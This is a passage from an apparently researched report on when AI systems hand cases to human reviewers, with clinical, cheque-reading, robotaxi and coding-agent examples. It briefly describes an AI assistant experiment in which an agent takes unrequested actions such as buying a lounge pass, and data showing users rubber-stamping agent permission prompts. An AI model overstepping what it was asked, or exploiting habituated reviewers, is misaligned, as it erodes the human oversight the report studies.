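| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. A replay that assumed clinicians would act as they do without AI would have underestimated the number of untreated patients.

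When the model gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient did not have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The predictions they still saw for the patient's other possible diseases may also have distracted them. Neither problem could arise in the wildlife experiment, where participants made only one decision per image. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had.

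The design leaves some doubt about the size of these effects. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. After collecting the data, Jabbour and colleagues also found a problem with the selection of cases.

The danger of showing people a wrong answer is clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

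### The mix of handed-off cases

Handing off can also send people an unusual mix of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained classifiers on data in which one class was rare and had them hand off 10% of cases. With social media posts, making a class rare in the training data raised its share of the hand-offs from about half to about 90%.

In an experiment on how the mix of cases affects reviewers, 226 people sorted 150 handed-off images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group received equal numbers of both, and in the other two groups 90% of the images were of one kind. Nobody told the participants about the mix or whether their answers were right.

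| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The averages for all images imply the two approximate figures.)

Participants were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. Pesenti and colleagues report no significant overall effect of the mix, apparently because their test weights the two kinds equally. But an operator cares about the share of all cases that end correctly, which was about ten points lower with the lopsided mixes. If participants who saw those mixes had been as accurate on each kind as the balanced group, they would have scored about 73% and 77% instead of 65% and 66%.

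A likely explanation is that participants expected a more even mix. In the lopsided groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong the longer a participant had been giving the same answer. Students do something similar in multiple-choice exams when the same letter has been right several times in a row.

#### When true problems are rare

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern, in which people miss rare cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) re-analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because the average student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

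People's expectations may explain the difference. The students knew that cancerous cells were rare, while the people sorting galaxies didn't know how common each type was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but judging by the cell experiments, a warning could replace one bias with another.

Feedback looks more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. A third of the images came with feedback. When cancerous cells also made up 20% of those images, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images to half reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast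 cells*, experts and novices adjusted to a new share of cancerous cells only if they received feedback.

These experiments did not involve hand-offs, but they matter for high targets because a stricter target makes errors rarer among the handed-off cases. In the worked example with an AUROC of 0.90, a 90% accurate model with a 99% target hands off 36% of cases, and a quarter of those contain an error. Raising the target to 99.9% lowers that share to about one in seven. For a 99% accurate model with a 99.9% target, it is about one in 33.

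A reviewer who checks that last model's answers is therefore looking for rare errors. If she missed half of them and made no other mistakes, the system's success rate would be 99.45% instead of 99.9%. Experiments that include many positive cases can underestimate how often reviewers miss rare errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that its high share of cancers may have made readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening.

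### Frequent requests

People might check each request more carefully if they receive fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, followed the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

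- Participants who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- In the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten. Participants blocked 53.9%.
- In the third group, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests, and they and their rules together blocked about 40%.

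The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with about eight in the first, but did not block more. Yan reports no test of the difference between these two groups. The third group blocked significantly less than the first, mainly because its members approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of how often people receive requests, because the three designs also differ in other ways. Each session lasted about 11 minutes, so the results cannot show what happens after months of requests.

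Records from software development cover a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, but they did not measure the quality of the code, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. About a third of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful with agents' permission requests over time.

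Fewer requests for confirmation do not always save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time when the agent asked for confirmation at chosen points along the way than when it asked only at the end, because an early mistake can force the user to redo everything after it.

### Learning to defer

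Learning to defer, as in Madras and colleagues' melanoma example, takes account of where the human is likely to err. In the general form that Palomba and colleagues describe, the system estimates how much likelier the human is to be right than the model:

advantage of handing off = P(human right) − P(model right)

It hands off the case if this advantage exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero if human time is free, and higher if reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases.

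Suppose a hospital has 200 patient records, and 100 of them do not show whether the patient was on dialysis. The model is right on 70% of these, and clinicians, who see the same incomplete records, are right on 60%. The other 100 mention tests at another hospital. The model is right on 88% of these, but clinicians can phone for the results and are right on 99%.

| Rule | Dialysis records | Outside-test records | Right in total |
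| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hand-offs | Model, 70 right | Model, 88 right | 158 (79%) |
| Hand off if the model is less than 85% sure | Clinician, 60 right | Model, 88 right | 148 (74%) |
| Hand off if the clinician is likelier to be right | Model, 70 right | Clinician, 99 right | 169 (84.5%) |

Both hand-off rules send 100 records to clinicians, but they select opposite ones. The confidence rule does worse than no hand-offs because it selects the records where clinicians help least.

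A system can learn the comparison by training one model to answer and another to predict the human's errors, then comparing the two confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train the answering model and the hand-off rule together. They designed the training objective so that, with enough data, minimising it leads to the best combined system.

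Both methods need examples of human answers, which usually come from people working without the system. The wildlife and galaxy experiments suggest that the same people may perform differently once the system chooses their cases and tells them why. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting the reviewer's estimated accuracy fall as her workload grows.

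### Measuring the effect near the threshold

An operator also needs to check whether the hand-offs in a running system improve its results. The check is simplest when the model also answers the cases it hands off, as in Palomba and colleagues' test on hateful social media posts. Humans were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the 10% of posts it handed off, so overall accuracy rose by about three points.

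The benefit can differ between groups. On chest X-rays, handing off raised accuracy by up to 26 points for the male patients whose cases went to a human. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a benefit for women, though Palomba and colleagues conclude that only men benefited.

When the model's answers on handed-off cases are unavailable, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, a method that economists use to study rules with a cut-off:

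1. Sort the cases by the score that decides whether to hand them off.
2. Fit one line to the model's accuracy on cases just on the kept side of the threshold, and another to the human's accuracy on cases just on the other side.
3. Extend both lines to the threshold. The gap between them estimates how much handing off changes accuracy for a case exactly at the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a confidence of 85%, where the lines give an accuracy of 85% for the model and 88% for the clinicians. Handing off a case at the threshold then raises its expected accuracy by three percentage points, so handing off slightly more cases should raise the success rate. If the clinicians were less accurate than the model at the threshold, the operator should hand off fewer cases. At the threshold that gives the highest success rate, the two accuracies should be equal.

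The method assumes that the expected accuracy of both the human and the model changes smoothly with the score near the threshold. An operator can find evidence against this assumption but cannot prove that it holds.

The method also needs a lot of data. In this example, even a simple comparison of the two sides would need about 1,000 cases on each to measure the gap to within three points. With 200 on each, the margin of error would be almost seven points. Most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real data were not statistically significant, which they attribute partly to small test sets. One exception was a gain of about 35 points at the threshold in the social media test, with 10% of posts handed off.

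Palomba and colleagues also assume that handing off one case does not affect the result on another. This assumption fails if reviewers tire as their workload grows, or if they do worse when most of their cases are alike. A large change in the threshold would alter both the workload and the mix of cases, so the gap measured at the old threshold might not predict the result. An operator can reduce this risk by moving the threshold in small steps and measuring the gap again after each one.

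## Clinical studies and records of systems in use

Working systems handle far more cases than any experiment, and the people who receive the hand-offs are doing their normal jobs. But few operators publish every number in the formula for system success. The published results for one cheque reader include its hand-off rate and its errors but nothing about the clerks who read the rest. Robotaxi companies report their crashes but keep their hand-off rates secret.

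### Cheques

LeCun and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe a system that reads the amount on a cheque. Several American banks had used it since June 1996, and it read millions of cheques a day. A hand-off is a rejected cheque, which goes to a human operator. The system decides as follows:

1. It finds the places on the cheque where the amount in numerals might be, and cuts the ink there into pieces that might be characters.
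2. A neural network scores each piece as every possible character.
3. A grammar of valid amounts rules out strings that could not be a sum of money. The system picks the best-scoring string that remains.
4. It compares that string's score with the scores of all the valid readings together, which gives an estimate of the probability that the reading is right. If the estimate is below the threshold, it rejects the cheque.

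The last step is needed because raw scores cannot be compared between cheques. Faint ink can lower the score of every reading of a cheque, even when only one amount is plausible.

The bank had told the designers that automation would start to pay if the machine read half the cheques correctly and got no more than 1% wrong. It could reject the other 49%. The table compares that minimum with results on 646 business cheques that the system had classed as machine-printed.

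| | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Errors among the cheques it read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's minimum | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Older system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The 1% is a share of all cheques, so it is the whole system's failure rate if the operators make no mistakes. Both systems had the same error rate, so the improvement was entirely in hand-offs, which fell by almost half. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger network trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easier to adjust.

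A 99% success rate was worth having for the bank even if clerks still had to read half the cheques. The bank could weigh the cost of a misread cheque against the cost of a clerk's time.

The evidence for the 1% error rate is thin because it rests on only about six errors in 646 cheques. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a sample of that size could contain at most two errors. The 17% rejection rate also applies only to machine-printed business cheques, on which the amount is harder to find than on personal cheques but much easier to read. The paper gives no rejection or error rates from the banks, and it does not measure the accuracy of the human operators, who could read the amount in words as well as the numerals. The machine read only the numerals.

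### Chest X-rays

Most AI systems for chest X-rays look for particular abnormalities, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) discusses using AI instead to identify X-rays with no relevant abnormality, so that no radiologist has to look at them. The system hands off all other X-rays to a radiologist.

The usual measure of success is sensitivity, which here means the share of abnormal films that the system passes to a radiologist. The work saved for radiologists depends on specificity, the share of normal films that the system clears. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues raised the required sensitivity from 98% to 99% and then to 99.9%, and the AI cleared a smaller share of normal films each time.

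How steeply it falls depends on how far the scores of normal and abnormal films overlap. The bell-curve model from the earlier worked example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, 600 of them abnormal, and the AUROC for telling abnormal films from normal ones is 0.95. These are invented numbers, not measurements of any product:

| Required sensitivity | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared by mistake | Hand-off rate |
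| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 243 of 400 (61%) | 12 | 74.5% |
| 99% | 200 of 400 (50%) | 6 | 79.4% |
| 99.9% | 89 of 400 (22%) | 0.6 | 91.0% |

Going from 98% to 99% sends radiologists 49 more films and catches six more abnormal ones, or about one for every eight extra films. Going from 99% to 99.9% sends them about 22 more films for each additional abnormal one caught. Chow described this pattern, in which each further error avoided requires more handoffs.

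The success rate on the films that nobody checks can differ from the system's sensitivity. In the example, the system clears 206 films at 99% sensitivity and six of them are abnormal, so selective accuracy is 97.1%. The result also depends on the mix of patients. If only 100 of the 1,000 films were abnormal, the same system at the same sensitivity would clear 451 films with one error, and its hand-off rate would be 55% instead of 79%. A clinic that mostly sees healthy people could therefore save much more work than a hospital ward using the same software.

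Studies that run the AI on stored films have the same limits as the replays of recorded agent runs. They also usually take their reference answers from radiologists who look at the same films. If a tumour is too faint for any of them to see, the film counts as normal, and a system that clears it is marked correct. Sensitivity also gives a missed tumour the same weight as a missed old rib fracture, unless the researchers grade the misses by severity.

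To certify a sensitivity of 99.9% with 95% confidence, a hospital would need nearly 3,000 abnormal films with no misses. It would have to collect many more films than that, because normal films don't count towards the total. Once the system reports alone, a miss may come to light only when the patient returns with symptoms, unless radiologists still read a random sample of the films it clears. In April 2026, Nash, Vaz and colleagues were still asking, in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, whether the United Kingdom could remove human review.

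### Breast screening

Breast screening has much stronger evidence, including a randomised trial with over 100,000 women. In standard double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. AI can save work by removing one of those readings, so a radiologist may still see every case. If so, the hand-off rate as defined in this report stays at 100%, but each case gets less human attention.

#### PRAIM

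*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It compares double reading with and without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3, which means about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

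Both groups kept double reading, so the comparison does not show what would happen if only one radiologist read each scan. PRAIM was also observational, and the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI. If they tended to use it for certain kinds of cases, or if the keenest users were also better at reading scans, part of the difference between the groups would not be due to the AI. The detection rate also counts only the cancers that radiologists found, so it does not show how many they missed.

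#### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial answers both objections by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, then following them to see who developed cancer before the next screening. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas on the mammograms and scored each one for risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026), one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

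Lund University, which ran the trial, reports a 44% cut in reading workload in *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026). That figure comes from the interim results, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Giving every woman one reading instead of two would have cut the workload by 50%, so the trial came close to the most that its rule could save.

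The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

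The data don't establish the 12% cut in interval cancers reported in AusDoc's headline, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That range does show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, which is what the trial was designed to test. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

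The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, or roughly 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. This matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. But although screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. The rest of the additional cancers may be tumours that would have been found at the next screening or later, or slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these apart.

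The program in MASAI both decided how many radiologists read each mammogram and showed them where to look, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A clinic that adopted only the routing rule might save the same amount of work but find fewer cancers.

#### A simulated saving

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluates Google's mammography system in the British National Health Service and shows how simulated use differs from live use. The researchers first ran the system on 115,973 stored mammograms. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the system would cut reading time by 32% and increase the number of cancers found by 17.7%. No radiologist worked with the system in this part, so the researchers had to assume how radiologists would respond to its results.

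They then connected the system to 12 working sites, where it scored 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The connection worked, but the new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibrating.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Reading work | Cancers found at screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRAIM | Live use, radiologists chose whether to use AI | Two readers in both groups | 6.7 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 |
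| MASAI | Live use, women assigned at random | 44% less | About 6.4 per 1,000, compared with 5.0 |
| Google system in the NHS | Simulation on stored mammograms | 32% less reading time | 17.7% more |

Only MASAI measured both the work saved and the cancers missed in the same live comparison, so its 44% is the most reliable of the three figures. It applies to one program at one threshold, and the trial did not test how much work a looser rule would have saved or how many cancers it would have missed.

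### Robotaxis

A driverless car can contact a remote worker in a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure. The worker might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars contact remote workers, per mile or per trip, and how often the worker's input changes what the car does.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists as its first finding that none of the driverless-vehicle companies would say how often their vehicles request human help. In the companies' letters (2026), Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla did not answer the question. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because the industry has no standard way of counting. Waymo called them trade secrets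 that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

#### What staffing reveals

According to Waymo's letter, about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, although not all the vehicles will be on the road at once. The fleet makes more than 400,000 paid trips and drives over four million miles a week.

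The staffing ratio sets an upper limit on the work that humans do, but the limit is too high to show much about how often the cars need help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or 106 seconds for each paid trip. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If one takes 30 seconds, the agents would have time for three or four requests on every trip, but they could equally be idle for most of their shift.

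The ratio is also out of date. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, nearly as many as it gave across its whole service in February. Those data don't include the number of agents it now has on duty.

#### What would count as a hand-off

Even a published request rate could overstate how often cars need human help. Waymo's cars may ask for advice when they could confidently proceed without it, and the company says they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Some requests only ask an agent to check whether the car is clean or empty. If a car sends 100 requests, resolves 90 itself, receives answers to the other ten and rejects one of those answers, its hand-off count could be 100, ten or nine, depending on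 whether requests, answers or accepted answers are counted. Senator Markey's question was about input that alters the driving plan, which corresponds to the smallest count and is the closest to this report's definition of a hand-off.

The kind of help differs between companies. At Waymo, Aurora and Zoox, remote workers give advice, which the software may or may not follow. Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, take control of a car that is nearly stationary and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at two miles per hour, but as of February had used it only in training. One remote intervention at Tesla could therefore involve far more human work than one at Waymo.

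The public measure of success is crashes. Waymo reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. This figure is a kind of system success rate because it covers the cars and the remote agents together. It does not show how the cars would do without advice or how often the advice is right.

According to Senator Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company had said that its software would ignore dangerous advice. One incident can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the review success rate is below 100% and that the car's own check on the advice can also fail.

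### Coding agents

Software developers now let coding agents work for long stretches, and the company that runs the agent can log every pause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with the company's agent Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides the sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

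A person can become involved in three ways, and only one of them is a hand-off in the ordinary sense:

- The agent stops and asks a question because it is unsure how to proceed. This is a hand-off.
- The program asks for permission before it runs a command. Its settings decide when this happens, whatever the agent's confidence.
- The user interrupts the agent without being asked.

#### Questions and interruptions

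Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder work, which would lead to more interruptions even if they supervised it the same way.

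On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This is some evidence that it stops when it has reason to. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the logs don't record what would have happened if it had continued.

The agent's reasons for stopping show that a better confidence score could remove few of the pauses. In 35% of pauses, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% it stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information. It asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. In 12% it needed a password or other access that even a more capable agent would have needed, and in 11% it sought approval.

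Anthropic reports a rate of human involvement together with a success rate only for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the most difficult tasks doubled. The models, the product and the employees' skills could all have changed over the five months, so this result is consistent with the trade-off between hand-offs and errors, which holds for a fixed system. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

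#### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts asking whether a command could run, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

The 97% approval rate may mean that nearly all the commands were harmless, in which case most of the prompts were unnecessary interruptions. It may also mean that users approved commands without reading them, in which case the prompts provided little protection. Anthropic thinks that most of the commands were routine and that many users were also clicking by reflex. The approval rate can't show how much each explanation contributed, because careful and careless users would both approve the commands if all of them were safe. The rejected plans show that many users of the same product do read what they are asked to approve when it covers the whole task.

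A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some time either done this or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that remained. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans, so most actions no longer wait for a person. This changed which actions reach users, so the earlier approval rate is a poor guide to the prompts they see now.

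The data are coarser for companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A model that classified the agents' actions labeled 87% of those on the simplest tasks, and 67% of those on highly complex ones, as having some human involvement. These figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes labeled actions this way when no human was involved. They also count any involvement, from approving each step to only setting the task, so they don't measure how often agents handed off to a human.

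All these numbers come from one developer, and Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for programming, where a user can often run the result to see whether it works. A lawyer or a doctor might have to repeat much of an agent's work to check it, and so might want it to ask more often.

### Why one table cannot hold these rates

The 9% for coding agents is a share of turns, so it doesn't show that they need less help than the systems for cheques (17%) or mammograms (100%). As with a robot's steps and tasks, the share of whole sessions with an interruption can be much higher. If interruptions were independent, it would be 61% for ten-turn sessions.

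The rate for robotaxis also depends on whether requests for help are counted per mile or per trip. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the cars drove more empty miles without asking for help, requests per mile would fall but requests per passenger trip would stay the same. Hand-offs also differ in how much work they take. A clerk types in a sum, a radiologist reads a set of images, and a programmer may have to study a plan for several minutes.

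Errors also vary in severity. The bank's 1% figure counts a cheque misread by one cent the same as a cheque misread by a thousand dollars, and the bank can correct both when it discovers them. But nobody would accept a 1% chance per trip of driving past a stopped school bus. Two systems with the same hand-off rate and the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do, and the one with the more harmful errors needs a stricter threshold, even if it then hands off more often.

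The hardest difference to correct for is how people establish the right answer. A second look at a cheque usually settles it, but with a mammogram it can take years, and the result depends on how long the researchers wait. In the British study, which followed women for 39 months, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%. In MASAI, which counted cancers for up to two years, ordinary double reading reached 73.8%. This gap could arise even if British and Swedish radiologists were equally skilled, because two readers catch more cancers than one, and a longer follow-up adds cancers that may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screening.

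The public learns whether a remote agent's advice was right only if an investigator looks into an incident. Records of coding sessions may rely on the model's own assessment of its work. An operator that knows little about outcomes will tend to record fewer errors, so its system can seem to need fewer hand-offs than one whose mistakes are always discovered.

Comparisons of handoff rates are reliable only within a single operation. LeCun and colleagues ran the old and new cheque readers on the same 646 cheques, at the same error rate and with the same definition of a rejection, so the fall in rejections from 31% to 17% is a real reduction in human work.

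## Documented practice: how the threshold is chosen and defended

The bank in LeCun and colleagues' study set its limits at the point where automation would become economically viable. An operator can also start from a declared success rate, from the hours its reviewers have available, or from the results people get without AI. These starting points can lead to very different thresholds for the same system.

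### The cost-ratio rule

A hand-off takes a reviewer's time, and a wrong answer can do harm. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold from these two losses. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right.

1. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error.
2. If it hands off, it incurs the cost of a hand-off, whatever its answer was.
3. Handing off is cheaper when the cost of a hand-off is less than (1 − p) × the cost of an error.

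Rearranging the last line gives the rule to hand off when

p < 1 − (cost of a hand-off / cost of an error)

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $2,000, an error costs 100 times as much as a review, so the threshold is 99%. By Chow's relation, the system should keep handing off cases until preventing one more error takes 100 reviews.

This form of the rule assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 94%, because a hand-off then carries a 5% risk of error as well as the cost of the review.

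The rule also works in reverse, to find from a threshold how much worse an error is taken to be than a review. A hospital that accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 85% is treating a wrong verdict as no worse than about seven reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of language models. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases at 53% accuracy, as if an error were about twice as bad as a hand-off. GPT-5-nano did so at 91%, as if an error were about 11 times as bad.

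#### What a biased score does

The cost-ratio rule requires scores that are true probabilities, while a target success rate only requires scores that rank the cases well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if every score is too high by some amount, this has the same effect as setting the threshold too low by that amount. They prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

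The earlier worked example, with a 90% accurate model, an AUROC of 0.90 and a perfect human, shows how much inflated scores can matter. Suppose one error is as bad as 100 reviews. With accurate scores and a 99% threshold, the system hands off 694 of 1,000 cases and makes about 1.3 errors, for a total loss equal to about 820 reviews. If its scores are four points too high, it keeps every case with at least a 95% chance of being right. It then hands off only 370 cases but makes 9.4 errors, and the total loss rises to about 1,310 reviews. Handing off every case would have taken 1,000 reviews.

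If the system's scores are instead two points too low, no answer can score above 98%, so the system hands off everything and is useless. The same bias would hardly matter if an error were considered four times as bad as a handoff, because the threshold would then be 75%.

Checking for such a bias takes many labelled cases. Among 1,000 answers that all score 99%, an operator would expect ten errors, but finding ten is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

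#### Unknown costs

The cost of an error is often hard to estimate, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge. A misread cheque has a clear cost, but people can disagree by a factor of ten about the cost of a missed kidney injury. If a review costs $20 and estimates of the cost of an error run from $1,000 to $10,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 98% to 99.8%. In the worked example, the hand-off rate would then range from 56% to 91%.

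Even so, a rough range can rule out some thresholds. On any of these estimates, a system that handed off only a third of its cases would make errors worth paying to prevent. The range also shows that a better estimate of the harm could be worth more to the operator than a better model.

### Declared targets

In many systems, someone simply declares the success rate to start from. Users choose it for Ren and colleagues' robots. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* gives the example of a surgical robot, which would have a much lower error tolerance than one tidying a living room, but suggests no figure for either.

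In research papers, the target success rates are usually experimental settings. Examples are the 85% in Ren and colleagues' kitchen and the 76% in the clinical replay, which was one of many targets that Chatrath and colleagues tried. These targets let researchers compare methods on equal terms, but they are not estimates of what a household or a hospital should accept.

An operator can derive a target success rate from the number of failures it can tolerate. A clinic with 20,000 cases a year that can accept 200 failures needs a 99% success rate, and one that can accept only 20 needs 99.9%. With the model from the worked example, the stricter target would take about 7,400 more reviews a year and prevent 180 failures.

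The main weakness of a declared target is that it can be a round number with no reasoning behind it. Its advantage is that outsiders can test whether the system meets it, which they can't easily do with a private estimate of costs. The operator can also translate the target into a cost ratio. In the worked example, preventing one more error takes 19 reviews at 99% success and 119 at 99.9%. A hospital that believes a wrong verdict is as bad as 100 wasted reviews should therefore aim much closer to 99.9% than to 99%.

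### Reviewers' available hours

When the number of reviewers is fixed, their working hours determine the hand-off rate, which in turn determines the success rate. Bondi and colleagues similarly fixed the hand-off rate for their wildlife photographs at 1%.

Suppose a hospital has 400 records a day and four clinicians who can each spend five hours reviewing them. At 15 minutes per record, they can review 80, or 20%. With the model from the worked example and clinicians who make no mistakes, the success rate would be 97.6%, or about nine failures a day. If one clinician is ill, the others can review only 60 records, and failures would rise to about 13.

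The hospital also has to decide how to fill the 80 places. It can wait until the end of the day and hand off the 80 lowest-scoring records, but then some urgent cases wait for hours. If it uses a fixed threshold that hands off 20% on average, it will hand off more than 80 records on nearly half of all days, even when the mix of patients does not change. To stay within capacity on about 39 days out of 40, it would need a threshold that hands off about 65 records on an average day.

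This method makes safety depend on the staff rota. A record that would have gone to a clinician on a quiet day may go unchecked on a busy one, although the patient's risk is the same. But a stricter threshold alone would not help if nobody had time for the extra reviews, because clinicians would have to hurry or the records would pile up. A better response is to calculate the success rate that the available hours allow and, if it is too low, to hire more reviewers or give the AI system fewer kinds of cases.

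### Comparison with people working alone

A system that replaces human work can also be judged against how well people do that work without it. In medicine, researchers often make this comparison with a non-inferiority trial. They choose in advance how much worse the new method may be, called the margin, and then test whether the data rule out anything worse than that. The MASAI trial used a 20% margin for interval cancers.

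Suppose clinicians working alone are right on 90% of records and the margin is two percentage points. The system passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is above minus two points. If the system is exactly as accurate as the clinicians, a trial would need about 3,500 records in each group to give it an 80% chance of passing.

The margin has to shrink as the work becomes more reliable. If people fail on only 1% of cases, a two-point margin would let the system fail three times as often as people do. Setting the margin at 20% of the failure rate would make it 0.2 points, and the trial would need about 39,000 cases in each group.

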